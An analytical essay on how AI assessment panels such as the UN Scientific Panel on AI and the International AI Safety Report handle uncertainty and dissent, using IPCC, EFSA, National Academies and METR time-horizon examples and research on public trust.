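By 2013 scientists had six more years of data, yet the range had widened. The Summary for Policymakers no longer gave a best estimate, citing in a footnote "a lack of agreement on values across assessed lines of evidence and studies". Several studies based on the warming observed since the 19th century pointed to about 2°C, while climate models averaged a little over 3°C.

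The IPCC's Fifth Assessment Report lowered the bottom of its range for climate sensitivity and explained why. Splitting the difference and printing 2.5°C would have looked more precise, but it would have hidden a conflict between two methods, at least one of which was misleading. The report also stated probability and confidence separately. It assigned high confidence to the likely range, but only medium confidence to the finding that a value above 6°C was very unlikely.

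Scientists later narrowed the range mostly by explaining the conflict. They found that parts of the eastern Pacific and the Southern Ocean had stayed relatively cool while other waters warmed, which favours low clouds that reflect sunlight. The warming seen so far therefore understated the warming to come, and the historical record no longer counted so strongly against values of 3°C or more. Better studies of clouds also made very low values implausible, and evidence from ancient climates made very high ones less likely.

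In 2020 Steven Sherwood and colleagues combined these three lines of evidence and looked for values compatible with all of them. They put the central two-thirds of the probability between 2.6°C and 3.9°C, close to the range that the IPCC adopted the next year. Some of the newest climate models gave values above 5°C, but the IPCC didn't take its range directly from the models.

An AI panel will often face conflicting evidence, as the IPCC did on climate sensitivity in its 2013 report. For example, laboratory tests might suggest that AI doubles programmers' output while company records show little change. The members can give the range, decline to give a best estimate and name the methods that conflict, which also helps researchers decide what to study next.

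### How long a task can AI complete?

In the summary of its Preliminary Report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cited a study that found the length of certain software tasks leading AI systems can complete had been doubling every four to seven months. The panel wrote that if this continues, AI agents will soon complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks.

The gap between four and seven months is larger than it looks. Take a hypothetical system that can complete 8-hour tasks today:

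- **Doubling every four months:** a year contains three doublings, so 8 × 2³ = 64 hours.
- **Doubling every seven months:** a year contains about 1.71 doublings, so 8 × 2^1.71 ≈ 26 hours.

That is eight working days compared with a little over three. After two years, the figures would be 512 hours and about 86 hours, or roughly 13 working weeks compared with two.

The two rates describe different periods. A chart in the same report, adapted from Epoch AI, gives a doubling time of 6.6 months for the earlier period and 4.6 months since October 2024. Readers of the summary could easily mistake them for the ends of a margin of error around a single rate. Rounding 4.6 months down to 4 also raises the projection for the 8-hour system after a year from about 49 hours to 64.

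The Panel's statement contains a measurement, a trend and an extrapolation, and the evidence for them differs in strength.

METR collects software and research tasks and records or estimates how long each takes a skilled person. It then runs AI agents on the tasks and fits a curve relating each agent's success rate to task length. An agent's "time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A horizon of eight hours doesn't mean the agent works for eight hours, or that an employer could give it a day's work and expect it to succeed.

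The choice of a 50% success rate greatly affects the estimated horizon. For Claude Opus 4.5, released by Anthropic in November 2025, METR estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. This difference helps explain why Bengio and colleagues wrote that agents could "reliably" complete some tasks of about half an hour, while the UN Panel's chart shows horizons of up to several hours.

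The estimates became less precise as the systems became too capable for the test. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, was about 14.5 hours, with a 95% interval from 6 to 98 hours. The top of that interval is 16 times the bottom, a difference of four doublings, or about 18 months of progress at the faster rate in the Panel's chart.

Critics also doubt that the tasks resemble real work, and METR has published some of the best evidence for this objection. Most of its tasks are self-contained, and a computer can score them. In 2025 METR gave an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from open-source software projects. The agent's code passed the projects' automatic tests 38% of the time, but none of it was ready to use. Developers have since replaced that model several times, so the figures are out of date, but passing a test still doesn't guarantee that the work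 is usable. METR also found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the software's regular maintainers. An "eight-hour task" may therefore take an experienced employee an hour or two.

Some of these errors matter less for the trend. If METR's timings were all five times too long, every horizon would shrink by the same factor and the doubling time would stay the same. The trend would be wrong only if the error changed with task length, which is possible because METR has had to estimate the times for many of its longest tasks. The date of the change in speed is also less certain than the rise itself, because analysts who choose the turning point after seeing the curve can mistake a few unusually good models for a lasting acceleration.

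The Panel's members made their forecast conditional by writing "if this rate of improvement continues". Mastrandrea and colleagues asked authors to rate such a condition separately from the finding that depends on it. Here the arithmetic is certain, so the uncertainty is in whether improvement will continue at this rate. Bengio and colleagues considered it plausible that progress up to 2030 could slow down, continue at recent rates or accelerate dramatically.

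Progress may already be faster than the Panel's range. At the 80% success rate, the horizon rose from about half an hour in late 2025 to three hours with Mythos by May 2026. This sixfold rise in roughly six months implies a doubling about every 2.3 months. Two data points are weak evidence of a trend, and METR revised its set of tasks between them, but they are a reason not to treat a doubling every four months as the fastest plausible rate.

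A panel could reasonably grade the three parts as follows.

| Part of the claim | Evidence and agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement: the newest systems' horizon in hours | Medium evidence, low agreement | Low for the exact figure |
| Trend: horizons on METR's tasks have doubled roughly every four to seven months | Medium evidence, medium agreement | Medium for the rate, high that the rise is steep |
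| Extrapolation: the same rate will hold for another year or more | Limited evidence, low agreement | None assigned |

The summary could then have read: "On one set of software tasks, the length of task that leading AI systems complete at a 50% success rate doubled about every 6.6 months until October 2024 and has doubled about every 4.6 months since (medium confidence). We can't say how long this will continue, or how well these tasks represent programmers' work." This is longer than the original, but a minister could tell which part to rely on.

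### How confidence ratings go wrong

Defining the terms doesn't ensure that authors use them consistently. Janzwood's *Confident, likely, or both* starts from critics' findings that the IPCC's terms were applied unevenly in the fifth assessment and that the differences between the scales were unclear. Even specialists count the scales differently. Janzwood counts three, treating evidence and agreement as a separate scale, while *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter in a book about the IPCC, describes two. The problem may be worse in social science. *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation* starts from the difficulty of applying the framework to research on whether policies work, and an AI panel will have to assess many studies of that kind.

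Uneven use of confidence ratings is hard to notice within a chapter, because each author team applies its own standards consistently. An editor can find it by listing every "high confidence" finding in the report next to its evidence. If one rests on 30 studies and another on two blog posts, someone should explain the difference or change a rating. The panel could also give two teams the same evidence and compare the confidence levels they choose. If computer scientists chose "high" and economists chose "low", the panel would learn that the two groups disagree about standards of proof, even though they use the same terms.

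Authors can also overrate agreement by separately counting papers that use the same data. The IPCC's guidance describes evidence as most robust when it comes from several consistent, independent lines. The Preliminary Report's references include a METR blog post from March 2025 and a conference paper by Thomas Kwa and colleagues, and its chart of time horizons comes from Epoch AI. All three sources report METR's measurements, so if METR had timed its tasks badly, all three would be wrong.

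To catch this, authors can trace each paper back to whoever collected the data and count each dataset once. For AI progress, that would lead them to a better check on METR's trend, the Epoch AI index in the other half of the Panel's chart. The index combines roughly 40 benchmarks, and its rate of increase rose from 8.1 to 15.3 points a year after April 2024. It isn't fully independent, because it covers many of the same models and developers may train their systems to do well on popular tests. But it draws on a much wider set of tests, so it is stronger evidence that progress has accelerated than another paper about METR's tasks would be.

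## Writing dissent into the report

A confidence rating can hide a dispute. When a 40-member panel reports a finding with "medium confidence", all the members may be moderately sure of it, or 20 may be certain while the other 20 think it is wrong. Readers can tell which is true only if the panel describes any disagreement in the report.

### The forms dissent can take

| Form | Who may use it | What the reader learns | When it fits |
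|---|---|---|---|
| Rival views in the main text | The authors, on behalf of any researchers | Each position, with its evidence and reasons | Researchers in the field disagree about something important |
| A range instead of one figure | The authors | How far apart the estimates are, but not why | The estimates measure the same thing and differ only in size |
| A footnote | Whoever the rules allow, such as governments or advisers | That somebody objects to one sentence, and sometimes why | The objection is narrow |
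| A signed minority statement | Members of the expert group | Who disagrees, and their full argument | A few members reject a major finding after long discussion |
| An appendix | Authors, editors or dissenting members | A longer account, if they turn to the back | The dispute is too long or technical for the main text |
| A state's reservation | Governments that approve the report | Which states object, with or without a scientific reason | A government disputes the wording or scope |

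Setting out rival views in the main text is the best way to include researchers who are not on the panel. Under the AI Safety Report's procedures, as summarised in the UK government notice *International AI Safety Report* (2024), authors should acknowledge where and why "the wider expert community" disagrees, and present the debate objectively.

Few ministers read appendices, so a panel that puts a dissent in one needs to mention it beside the finding. A few words are enough, such as "two members disagree, for reasons given in appendix B".

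Signatures let readers check dissenters' expertise and employers, but they can also expose dissenters to pressure. A member who works for an AI company might hesitate to sign a statement criticising its safety tests. The panel could identify dissenters by field instead, but this hides very little on a small panel. "One economist disagrees" would identify Leslie Teo, who appears to be the UN Panel's only economist.

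States don't approve the UN Panel's reports, so they can't attach reservations to them. A government that rejects a finding can say so at the Global Dialogue, but its objection won't appear in the report.

### What IPCC authors must record

The IPCC makes reporting disagreement part of its authors' job, so dissenters don't have to negotiate for space. Under its 2013 procedures, the IPCC expects each chapter's lead authors to identify "disparate views for which there is significant scientific or technical support", along with the arguments for them. This applies to the first draft and every revision. Lead authors must also record views that "cannot be reconciled with a consensus view" but are still scientifically or technically valid.

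These rules protect different people. Suppose 30 glaciologists expect an ice shelf to last the century, while one has a sound calculation that it will break up within decades. The rule on valid views would help the lone scientist because it depends on the quality of the argument, but the rule on disparate views might not, because the position has little support.

The IPCC also considers it important to describe controversial views, particularly those relevant to the policy debate. An author short of space should therefore explain a dispute that affects the height of sea walls before one that interests only specialists. In Technical Papers, which are short reports based on earlier assessments, the IPCC allows a footnote to include differing views that governments raised in the final review if the paper doesn't adequately reflect them.

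The weakness in these rules is that the IPCC doesn't define "significant" support or a "valid" view. The lead authors interpret both terms, and the dissenter is often disputing their consensus. As a check, each chapter normally has two to four review editors, who must ensure that the text adequately reflects "genuine controversies". If significant scientific differences remain, the review editors must also ensure that an annex describes them.

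### Opposed positions in the Preliminary Report

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has no such written duties. Its Preliminary Report describes itself as "a broad consensus among its members" and adds that nobody has to endorse every point. It also says the members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", where "unilateral" is presumably a mistake for "unanimous". The report contains no minority statement, and its main text sets out opposed positions in only a few places.

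Economists' disagreements get the most space. The Panel's members wrote that forecasts of AI's economic effects "span an order of magnitude". Over ten years, AI adds less than 1% to total factor productivity in the lowest forecasts, and GDP is 5% to 7% higher in intermediate estimates. In one scenario of full automation, wages fall sharply and output rises roughly tenfold, a gain far more than an order of magnitude above the other forecasts. The members attributed the differences to assumptions about how quickly firms adopt AI and how many new tasks it creates. They didn't explain which assumptions they found more credible, or whether they disagreed about this among themselves.

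In a more specific footnote to the same passage, the members drew on the survey by Karger and colleagues and wrote that the experts' debate is about how labour markets absorb AI, "not whether AI advances". But at the press conference on the day of publication, the Panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, gave almost the opposite explanation. He told reporters that economists typically reach different conclusions because they have "a different mental picture of where AI will go", according to the United Nations transcript. Bengio was answering a question on the spot, and the footnote is about a single survey, whose results do support it. Even so, the co-chair's explanation of a major dispute differed from the report's, and a finance minister who had only the report would not have known.

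The Panel's treatment of elections is less consistent. In a box on deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video), the members wrote that some experts link recent cases to AI-enabled interference while "others contest that characterization". They didn't identify either group, give its reasons or cite a source for the claim. But in the main chapter on the evidence, they referred to "documented cases of elections being heavily influenced by AI-generated deepfakes". A reader of that chapter would take this influence as established, although the box presents it as contested. The members handled a narrower dispute better in the same box. They described a test in which a platform reportedly showed accounts several times more content supporting one presidential candidate than a rival, and added that the platform disputed the findings.

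The report leaves out some disagreements. At the press conference, Bengio said that some researchers think AI progress has plateaued, though he saw no evidence of this, while others expect rapid progress to continue. He also said that the report "really hammers" uncertainty about the future. But its passage on possible trajectories gives a single sequence, from early AI agents in the short term to self-improving agents in the long term. The members mentioned shortages of energy and high-quality data as obstacles, but not that some researchers expect progress to stall.

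Definitions can hide disputes too. Salvaggio traced the wording of major policy definitions of AI from 2019 to 2026 and found that they increasingly distance AI systems from the people who build them. The Panel's definition draws on earlier ones from the OECD and the EU's AI Act. The Panel could have printed the OECD's wording next to its own and explained why it made changes.

The report ends with a list of seven evidence gaps, including AI's effects on jobs and the environment, and whether governance instruments work. The list is useful, but it doesn't replace an account of disputes in which some researchers believe they know the answer but have reached opposite conclusions. A government can fund research to fill a gap. When experts disagree, it also needs to know each side's arguments, because it may have to act before anyone settles the question.

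A week after publication, the Umeå researchers complained in Tech Policy Press that the Panel had presented "a smoothed broad consensus" despite its mandate to document disagreement. They asked it to explain how it handles minority positions and to set out competing views, with the basis and strength of evidence for each. They also asked it to publish meeting summaries and records of its deliberations.

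The criticism is mostly right, although the researchers misquoted the disclaimer as "no member endorses every point". The Panel wrote only that no member is expected to endorse every point, so some may well do so. Publishing records of deliberations could lead members to stop admitting doubts, if they expect the press to report them. A list of the positions the Panel considered, with its reasons for accepting or rejecting each, would give readers most of what they need without identifying who said what.

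The Panel does not appear to have replied to the criticism. The closest it came to a defence was a week earlier, when Maria Ressa told the press conference that the most contested findings had required the most evidence and negotiation. She called the report "the minimum we all agree on". That description is hard to reconcile with the disclaimer, since a report that members don't have to endorse in full may contain claims that some of them reject. The Panel could resolve this by marking the findings that every member accepts.

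### Dissent in the AI Safety Report

The AI Safety Report has been more open about disagreement from the start. In the foreword to the May 2024 interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio (2024) promised to treat disagreement with "intellectual honesty". In the summary, the 75 contributors wrote that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major".

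They also explained that experts often disagree about large-scale risks because they have different expectations about what steps society will take to limit the risks, how well those steps will work, and how fast AI will improve in the meantime. A minister can learn from this that the experts are partly disagreeing about what ministers will do. Two experts who agree completely about the technology may still disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, because one expects strict safety rules and the other expects none.

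Other passages are less informative. The contributors wrote that some experts think a slowdown in AI progress is "by far most likely", while others think extremely rapid progress is "possible or likely". These positions are compatible, because someone can expect a slowdown and still think rapid progress possible. The reader also can't tell how many experts hold each view. The UK government's web page for the interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, adds that researchers debate whether AI has made significant progress on fundamental challenges such as causal reasoning. Unlike the disagreement about future progress, this dispute is about what AI can already do.

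The interim edition also has a one-page section called "Differing views", between the chair's closing note and the glossary. It reportedly contains an objection from Ireland's member of the advisory panel, Ciarán Seoighe. Seoighe described an Irish objection in Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’* (January 2025). Experts in Ireland had wanted earlier drafts to cover AI's effects on fundamental human rights, and he said that the team in the UK had dealt with this in later versions. Susan Leavy, an AI ethicist at University College Dublin, also joined the core writing group. It isn't clear whether the human rights objection is the one in the interim edition.

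Changing the text was better for the Irish experts than a footnote would have been. But readers of the final version can't see that earlier drafts said less about human rights, or that the authors added more only after someone objected. A short list of the main changes between drafts, with reasons, would preserve that information.

The full edition that followed, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), put the main disagreements in the text. It described three positions on the risk of losing control of AI within the next several years. Some experts consider this implausible, some consider it likely, and others think it has a modest probability but deserves attention because the harm would be so great. This is clearer than the interim edition's account of AI progress because the positions are distinct. The third position also shows that experts can agree that an outcome is fairly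 unlikely and still disagree about whether to worry.

The 2026 edition continues to describe disagreements in the main text, including experts' differing views on loss of control. A future edition could also state how common each view is, using the kind of data that the Forecasting Research Institute's surveys already collect.

### Bisphenol A, world agriculture and car safety

Other assessment bodies have dealt with disagreement more formally. One case involved bisphenol A, a chemical that manufacturers have used in plastics and food-can linings. In 2015 the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses food risks for the EU, set a temporary safe limit of 4,000 nanograms (billionths of a gram) per kilogram of body weight per day. In April 2023 EFSA cut the limit to 0.2 nanograms, a 20,000-fold reduction. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment disagreed and proposed 200 nanograms.

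| Assessment | Safe daily intake per kilogram | For a 60 kg adult |
|---|---|---|
| EFSA, 2015 (temporary) | 4,000 nanograms | 240,000 nanograms |
| EFSA, 2023 | 0.2 nanograms | 12 nanograms |
| German institute, 2023 | 200 nanograms | 12,000 nanograms |

Article 30 of the EU's General Food Law of 2002 requires EFSA and any EU or national body that disagrees substantially with it about the science to cooperate to resolve the difference. If they can't, they must publish a joint document that clarifies the contested issues and identifies the uncertainties in the data. EFSA published one such document with the German institute and another with the European Medicines Agency, which also disputed EFSA's method.

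The documents show that much of the dispute was about which biological effect to base the limit on. EFSA started from an increase in a type of immune cell in mice. It estimated the equivalent human dose at 8.2 nanograms per kilogram, then divided by a safety factor of 50, which gives about 0.2. Its critics questioned whether a rise in these cells is harmful in itself or reliably leads to harm. The German institute based its own limit on reduced sperm counts.

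The two bodies published both limits and the reason for the gap, so a food regulator could see that the choice depended largely on how to interpret a change in immune cells. A range of "0.2 to 200 nanograms" would have been almost useless to the regulator, and neither body would have defended the average.

The 2008 International Assessment of Agricultural Knowledge, Science and Technology for Development recorded dissent in a less useful way. Governments met in Johannesburg that April to approve its summary, and 58 eventually did so. Australia, Canada and the United States did not fully approve it and entered reservations in an annex. Australia wrote that it could not agree with all the report's assertions and options, but did not specify which ones it rejected. China and the United States objected in a footnote that the biotechnology section was not balanced and comprehensive. These notes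 show which governments objected, but not which evidence they thought had been misjudged.

The biotechnology companies Monsanto and Syngenta had already withdrawn from the assessment, complaining that the drafts treated genetically modified crops unfairly. Withdrawing attracts attention, but it leaves the report without the critics' evidence. Critics can also claim that the authors refused to listen, while the authors can claim that the companies left because they were losing the argument. An AI panel could face the same problem if a member from a large developer resigned over a chapter on safety testing. It could reduce the damage by offering any departing member a page in the report to explain which findings they rejected and why.

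Committees of the US National Academies, which advise the American government on science, try to reach consensus. A member who can't accept a conclusion has a formal right to write a short statement explaining why, and the Academies publish it with the report.

A committee used this procedure in a 2002 report on fuel-economy standards. Most members concluded that the shift to smaller, lighter cars in the late 1970s and early 1980s had probably led to 1,300 to 2,600 additional crash deaths in 1993. David Greene and Maryann Keller argued in a dissent, printed as an appendix, that the uncertainty was much greater than the majority had acknowledged and that the effect on deaths might have been zero. The main text attributes the estimate to a majority of the committee, so readers who skip the appendix still know that the members disagreed.

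The American procedure would suit the UN Panel best, because the Panel's members, like those of an Academies committee, serve as individuals. Greene and Keller rejected one conclusion but still put their names to the rest of the report. The sign-off Bengio described in June 2026 doesn't clearly allow this. The European rule would be more useful for disagreements between institutions. If the UN Panel and the AI Safety Report reached different conclusions about the same risk, a joint document could save governments from working out why, though neither body is required to write one.

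### Ice sheets and the 2007 sea-level projections

A report can mention a disagreement and still mislead readers. In 2001, the IPCC projected that seas would rise by 9 to 88 centimetres by 2100. Its next assessment, in 2007, projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s, measured from the end of the 20th century. A coastal planner who compared the two could easily have concluded that the worst case had become less severe.

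The 2007 range for sea-level rise excluded any future rapid changes in ice flow. Satellites had recently shown some glaciers in Greenland and Antarctica flowing faster towards the sea, but the computer models of the time couldn't simulate this well. The summary stated the exclusion and added that the upper figures would be 10 to 20 centimetres higher if ice loss grew in line with temperature, which would raise the top of the range to as much as 79 centimetres. It also warned that larger values could not be ruled out.

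The IPCC disclosed the problem, and its authors had a good reason not to publish a number they couldn't support. But a planner can put "59 centimetres" into a design, while "larger values" provides no figure to use. The authors quantified what they agreed about and left the rest to a caveat, which made the part they understood least the easiest to overlook.

Later that year Michael Oppenheimer, Brian O'Neill, Mort Webster and Shardul Agrawala criticised this approach in the journal *Science*. They asked the IPCC to explore uncertainty more fully and, where computer models represented a process poorly, to give comparable weight to evidence from observations, past climates and theory. They also proposed that assessments describe the range of views among the experts, emphasising where they had disagreed.

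The IPCC's sixth assessment, published in 2021, came closer to this. It gave a likely sea-level rise of 63 to 101 centimetres above the 1995–2014 average by 2100 under very high emissions. It stated separately that a rise approaching 2 metres could not be ruled out, because of deep uncertainty about how ice sheets behave. It assigned low confidence to this higher figure and presented it as a low-likelihood, high-impact outcome.

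The separate statement helps because different readers need different numbers. A town replacing a beach café can reasonably plan for the likely range. The owner of a nuclear power station on the coast needs to know about the 2 metres, even if most scientists doubt it will happen this century. Widening the main range to 2 metres would have overstated the support for that figure, while leaving the figure out would have repeated the problem of 2007.

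AI panels could treat extreme outcomes the same way. The UN Panel's members wrote in their summary that the gap between AI's capabilities and methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". They gave no probability or confidence level and did not explain why some researchers doubt it. A separate passage could describe the outcome, the evidence for and against it, and the spread of expert estimates. Both readers who worry about the risk and those who think it exaggerated would then have specific claims to assess.

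### Which views deserve space

Reporting dissent could give a poorly supported view more credibility than it deserves, as happened in American newspapers' coverage of climate change. In a 2004 study of 636 articles published between 1988 and 2002, Maxwell and Jules Boykoff found that just over half gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to global warming and the view that natural variation alone could explain it. The reporters were following a normal rule of fairness, but they made scientists seem far more divided than they were.

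Assessment panels face the same temptation, especially when a dissenting member is eminent or threatens to resign. Companies can also pay for research that keeps a question looking open. A panel needs a reason to exclude weak dissent that it could defend in public, and it should apply the same standard to views its members like. Four questions would help:

1. **Can other researchers check it?** The view should rest on data or a worked argument that others can examine. A member's reputation isn't enough.
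2. **Does the evidence leave it open?** A view that good evidence has already refuted doesn't belong among the live positions.
3. **Would it matter if it were right?** The view should change the finding, or a decision that depends on it.
4. **What would count against it?** Its supporters should be able to name a result that would make them less confident.

A view that passes all four should appear beside the finding it disputes, even if only one member holds it. If a view fails either of the first two, the panel can leave it out or, if many people outside the field believe it, mention it briefly and explain what is wrong with it. If it fails only the third, it can go in an appendix. If it fails the fourth, the authors should check whether the dispute is really about values.

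The 2007 concern about ice sheets passes easily. Scientists could check the satellite measurements, nobody had shown that the faster flow would stop, and the consequences for coastal cities were large. Further measurements could also have counted against it, if they had shown the glaciers slowing down. The claim that AI systems can't do advanced mathematics fails the second question, because their gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad have already refuted it.

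The view that AI progress will soon stall deserves a place in the report, though not an equal share of the chapter. Bengio was right that a belief in a plateau needs evidence, and the measurements in the Preliminary Report are evidence against one. But shortages of energy and data could still slow progress, researchers can check whether they do, and a government planning its investments would want to know. The Panel could write: "Some researchers expect progress to slow because of shortages of energy and high-quality data. Measurements up to May 2026 show no slowdown." Readers would learn that the disagreement exists and which side has more evidence at present.

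The space given to a dissent should depend on the evidence for it, not on how many members hold it or how strongly they feel. Whoever has the final say on printing a dissent should also give written reasons for leaving one out, because a majority can use an evidence test to exclude inconvenient views as well as baseless ones.

### A model dissent note

In a good dissent note, the dissenters identify the words they dispute, state what they accept, give their reasons, propose other wording and name a result that would change their minds. The invented example below responds to the Preliminary Report's sentence about deepfakes and elections.

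> In this invented example, three members reject the words "heavily influenced". They accept that deepfakes of candidates circulated before several elections, and that chatbots have changed voters' attitudes in laboratory experiments. However, they know of no study that measured how many votes a deepfake changed in a real election. They would write: "Deepfakes have circulated before elections, but their effect on the results is unknown." They would change their minds if a study found that people who had seen a deepfake voted clearly differently from similar people who had not. The other 37 members think the documented cases are enough to justify the original wording.

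## What readers make of stated uncertainty and visible disagreement

A dissent note helps only the people who read it, and many ministers will read only the summary of a panel's report. The drafters therefore have to decide how much uncertainty and disagreement to include in the summary. Readers will be surer than the evidence allows if the drafters leave it out, but may lose trust in the panel or miss its main findings if they include all of it.

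Researchers have run dozens of experiments on how people react to stated uncertainty and visible disagreement. Most of the experiments tested members of the public who read about climate change, health or official statistics, and none appear to have used AI assessments. The results still support giving uncertainty in numbers in a summary wherever the evidence allows, and describing any dispute that could change a government's decision. Other disputes can stay in the chapters.

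### How people read probability words

The IPCC's likelihood terms work only if readers understand them as the IPCC intended. In a study published in 2014, the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues tested this with 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages. Participants read IPCC statements containing words such as "unlikely" and estimated the probability the IPCC meant. Some saw only the words, and others also saw the numerical range. According to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, about 27% of the 10,000 participants interpreted the words as intended, and the share rose to 40% when the numbers were included.

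Readers' estimates were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, so they judged "very unlikely" events too likely and "very likely" events not likely enough. An AI panel that relied on words alone could therefore lead readers to overestimate the chance of a remote catastrophe and underestimate the chance of a well-supported forecast in the same summary. Adding numerical ranges reduced the problem in almost every country, but 60% of readers who saw them still got the meaning wrong.

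Translation adds to the difficulty. *Lost in translation?* found that Chinese readers' interpretations of the IPCC's probability terms were much further from the official definitions than British readers' and varied more. The UN Panel writes for 193 states, and a range such as "65–75%" is easier to translate than a word such as "likely".

In a proposal to the IPCC, Budescu (2016) recommended printing numbers beside the words and letting authors narrow the range when they know more. If "likely" normally meant 60–85%, for example, they could write "likely (65–75%)". Some IPCC authors saw no need for a change. Verma, Howgego and Padma quoted N. H. Ravindranath, who helped draft a summary for policymakers, as saying that officials from 195 countries had understood the wording and that none "raised any serious objection". But an official who has misread "likely" has no reason to object, so only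 a test of what the officials understood could have settled the matter.

### Whether ranges reduce trust

Drafters may also worry that a range will make the panel look incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people in total. In the first, 1,122 people read about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global temperature. One group saw a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Another also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Average trust in the number, on a seven-point scale, was 4.52 for the single figure, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the vague words. Only the vague words caused a statistically significant drop.

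The table pools the team's four online experiments and gives effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

| Compared with a single figure | Adding a numerical range | Adding vague words |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

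The fifth experiment took place on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about an article on unemployment. Some saw a rate of "3.9%" and others saw the same rate followed by "between 3.7% and 4.1%". Those who saw the range considered the figure slightly less certain, but their trust in the figure and in the statisticians who produced it did not change significantly.

Adding only "estimated" or "around" failed for a different reason, because readers did not notice any uncertainty. Drafters who write that AI has affected "an estimated 20% of jobs" may feel they have disclosed the uncertainty, but a minister reading the summary is unlikely to notice it.

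AI panels often have much wider ranges to report than the BBC did. In one of the online experiments, van der Bles and colleagues used a fall in unemployment of 116,000, with a range from 17,000 to 215,000. The top of that range is nearly 13 times the bottom, which is close to the spread in METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. Readers who saw the best estimate and the range trusted the number about as much as those who saw the estimate alone. Readers who saw only the range trusted it about half a point less. This is a reason for a panel to print a best estimate when it has one, though not to invent one. But the result is fragile, because writing "±99,000" after the estimate gives readers the same information as the range, yet it reduced trust by about as much as showing only the range did.

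Larger studies support the general finding. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) tested COVID-19 statistics on 10,519 people and found that giving a range slightly reduced trust in the number but not in its source. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of 28 studies, found no overall effect on trust in the source, and 23 of the studies had individually found none. But most of the studies used invented communicators, and readers may react differently to a panel whose co-chairs they have already seen on television.

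An average can also hide opposite reactions. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) found in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* that the effect of stating uncertainty on trust depends on whether the evidence fits what readers already believe. A minister who has promised an AI-led boom and one who has promised to protect workers may react quite differently to the same range.

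### When experts disagree in public

Readers may react differently to uncertainty about a quantity than to disagreement among experts, though the two can seem the same to a drafter. Gustafson and Rice (2020), in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, examined 68 experiments with 38,947 participants. They distinguished four kinds of uncertainty: numerical ranges and probabilities, gaps in knowledge, the general possibility that science will change, and disagreement among experts or studies. Ranges and probabilities had positive effects or none. Disagreement never had a positive overall effect, and it had a negative one in 17 of the 48 papers they reviewed.

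The contrast is probably less sharp than it seems. Gustafson and Rice recorded the direction of each effect instead of calculating an average size, and many of the experiments were small. When researchers pool effect sizes, they find that disagreement makes attitudes less favourable by only about 0.12 standard deviations on average.

The findings also depend on what the experiments counted as negative. For seven of the 17 papers, the review lists an overall drop only in certainty, either the readers' own or the certainty they attributed to scientists. If scientists really are divided, readers who become less certain have understood the text. Several other papers tested a misleading "dispute" about vaccine safety, on which scientists overwhelmingly agree. Neither group of papers shows that an accurate account of a real dispute does harm.

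The most worrying result for a panel is that dissent by even a small minority of scientists reduced public support for environmental policy. Aklin and Urpelainen (2014), in *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy*, surveyed 1,000 Americans and varied what they read about how far scientists agreed on an environmental problem. Support for policies to address the problem was highest among people who read nothing about the scientific debate, which suggests that they had assumed near-unanimity. Aklin and Urpelainen concluded that a stronger consensus would not raise support "unless skeptical voices become almost silent".

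Distrust of scientists may reverse the effect. According to Gustafson and Rice's review, Aklin and Urpelainen tested agreement levels of 60%, 80% and 98%, and higher agreement increased support only among people who already trusted scientists. It reduced support among those who did not, possibly because near-unanimity looked to them like collusion. The review lists a larger sample than the 1,000 people in the original summary, so this finding may rest on additional data. If the finding is right, a panel that hid its disagreements to win over sceptics could make them more suspicious.

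The wording of a dispute also affects how readers judge the experts. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes research on the supposed link between aluminium and Alzheimer's disease. Experts lost more credibility when half asserted the link and half denied it than when all of them agreed that the matter was uncertain. If both sides of a real dispute accept a description of what they disagree about, the summary can say so without diluting the dispute. Readers will then see experts explaining a problem together instead of contradicting each other.

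### Disputes that interested parties could exploit

Some people would conclude from Aklin and Urpelainen's experiment that a panel should keep small disputes out of its summary. They could also cite *Support for climate policy and societal action are linked to perceptions* (Ding, Maibach and colleagues, 2011), which noted that organised opponents of climate laws had tried to convince Americans that scientists disagreed widely. In the paper's survey, people who believed this were less likely to support climate policy, though a survey can't establish which belief came first. An AI company that wanted to avoid a safety rule could use the same tactic with only one sentence from the summary.

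Official bodies can also spread doubt. *CDC communication undermines trust in vaccines* (2026) found that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's framing of vaccine information in terms of uncertainty raised doubts, lowered people's intention to get vaccinated and encouraged them to deny science. *Epistemic Trust in Scientific Experts* discusses philosopher Stephen John's more general argument that honest statements of uncertainty are easy to distort when the public has a false picture of how science works.

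These dangers justify keeping out only baseless disputes, which an evidence test for dissent already does. When a dispute is genuine, lower support for a policy may be a sensible response. A finance minister might reasonably spend less on retraining after learning that a quarter of the experts doubt that AI is the cause of job losses. If drafters hid that doubt to protect the retraining budget, they would be making the minister's decision themselves. *Epistemic Trust in Scientific Experts* similarly argues that experts should be open about uncertainty and their own value judgements so that they don't take too much power from elected policymakers.

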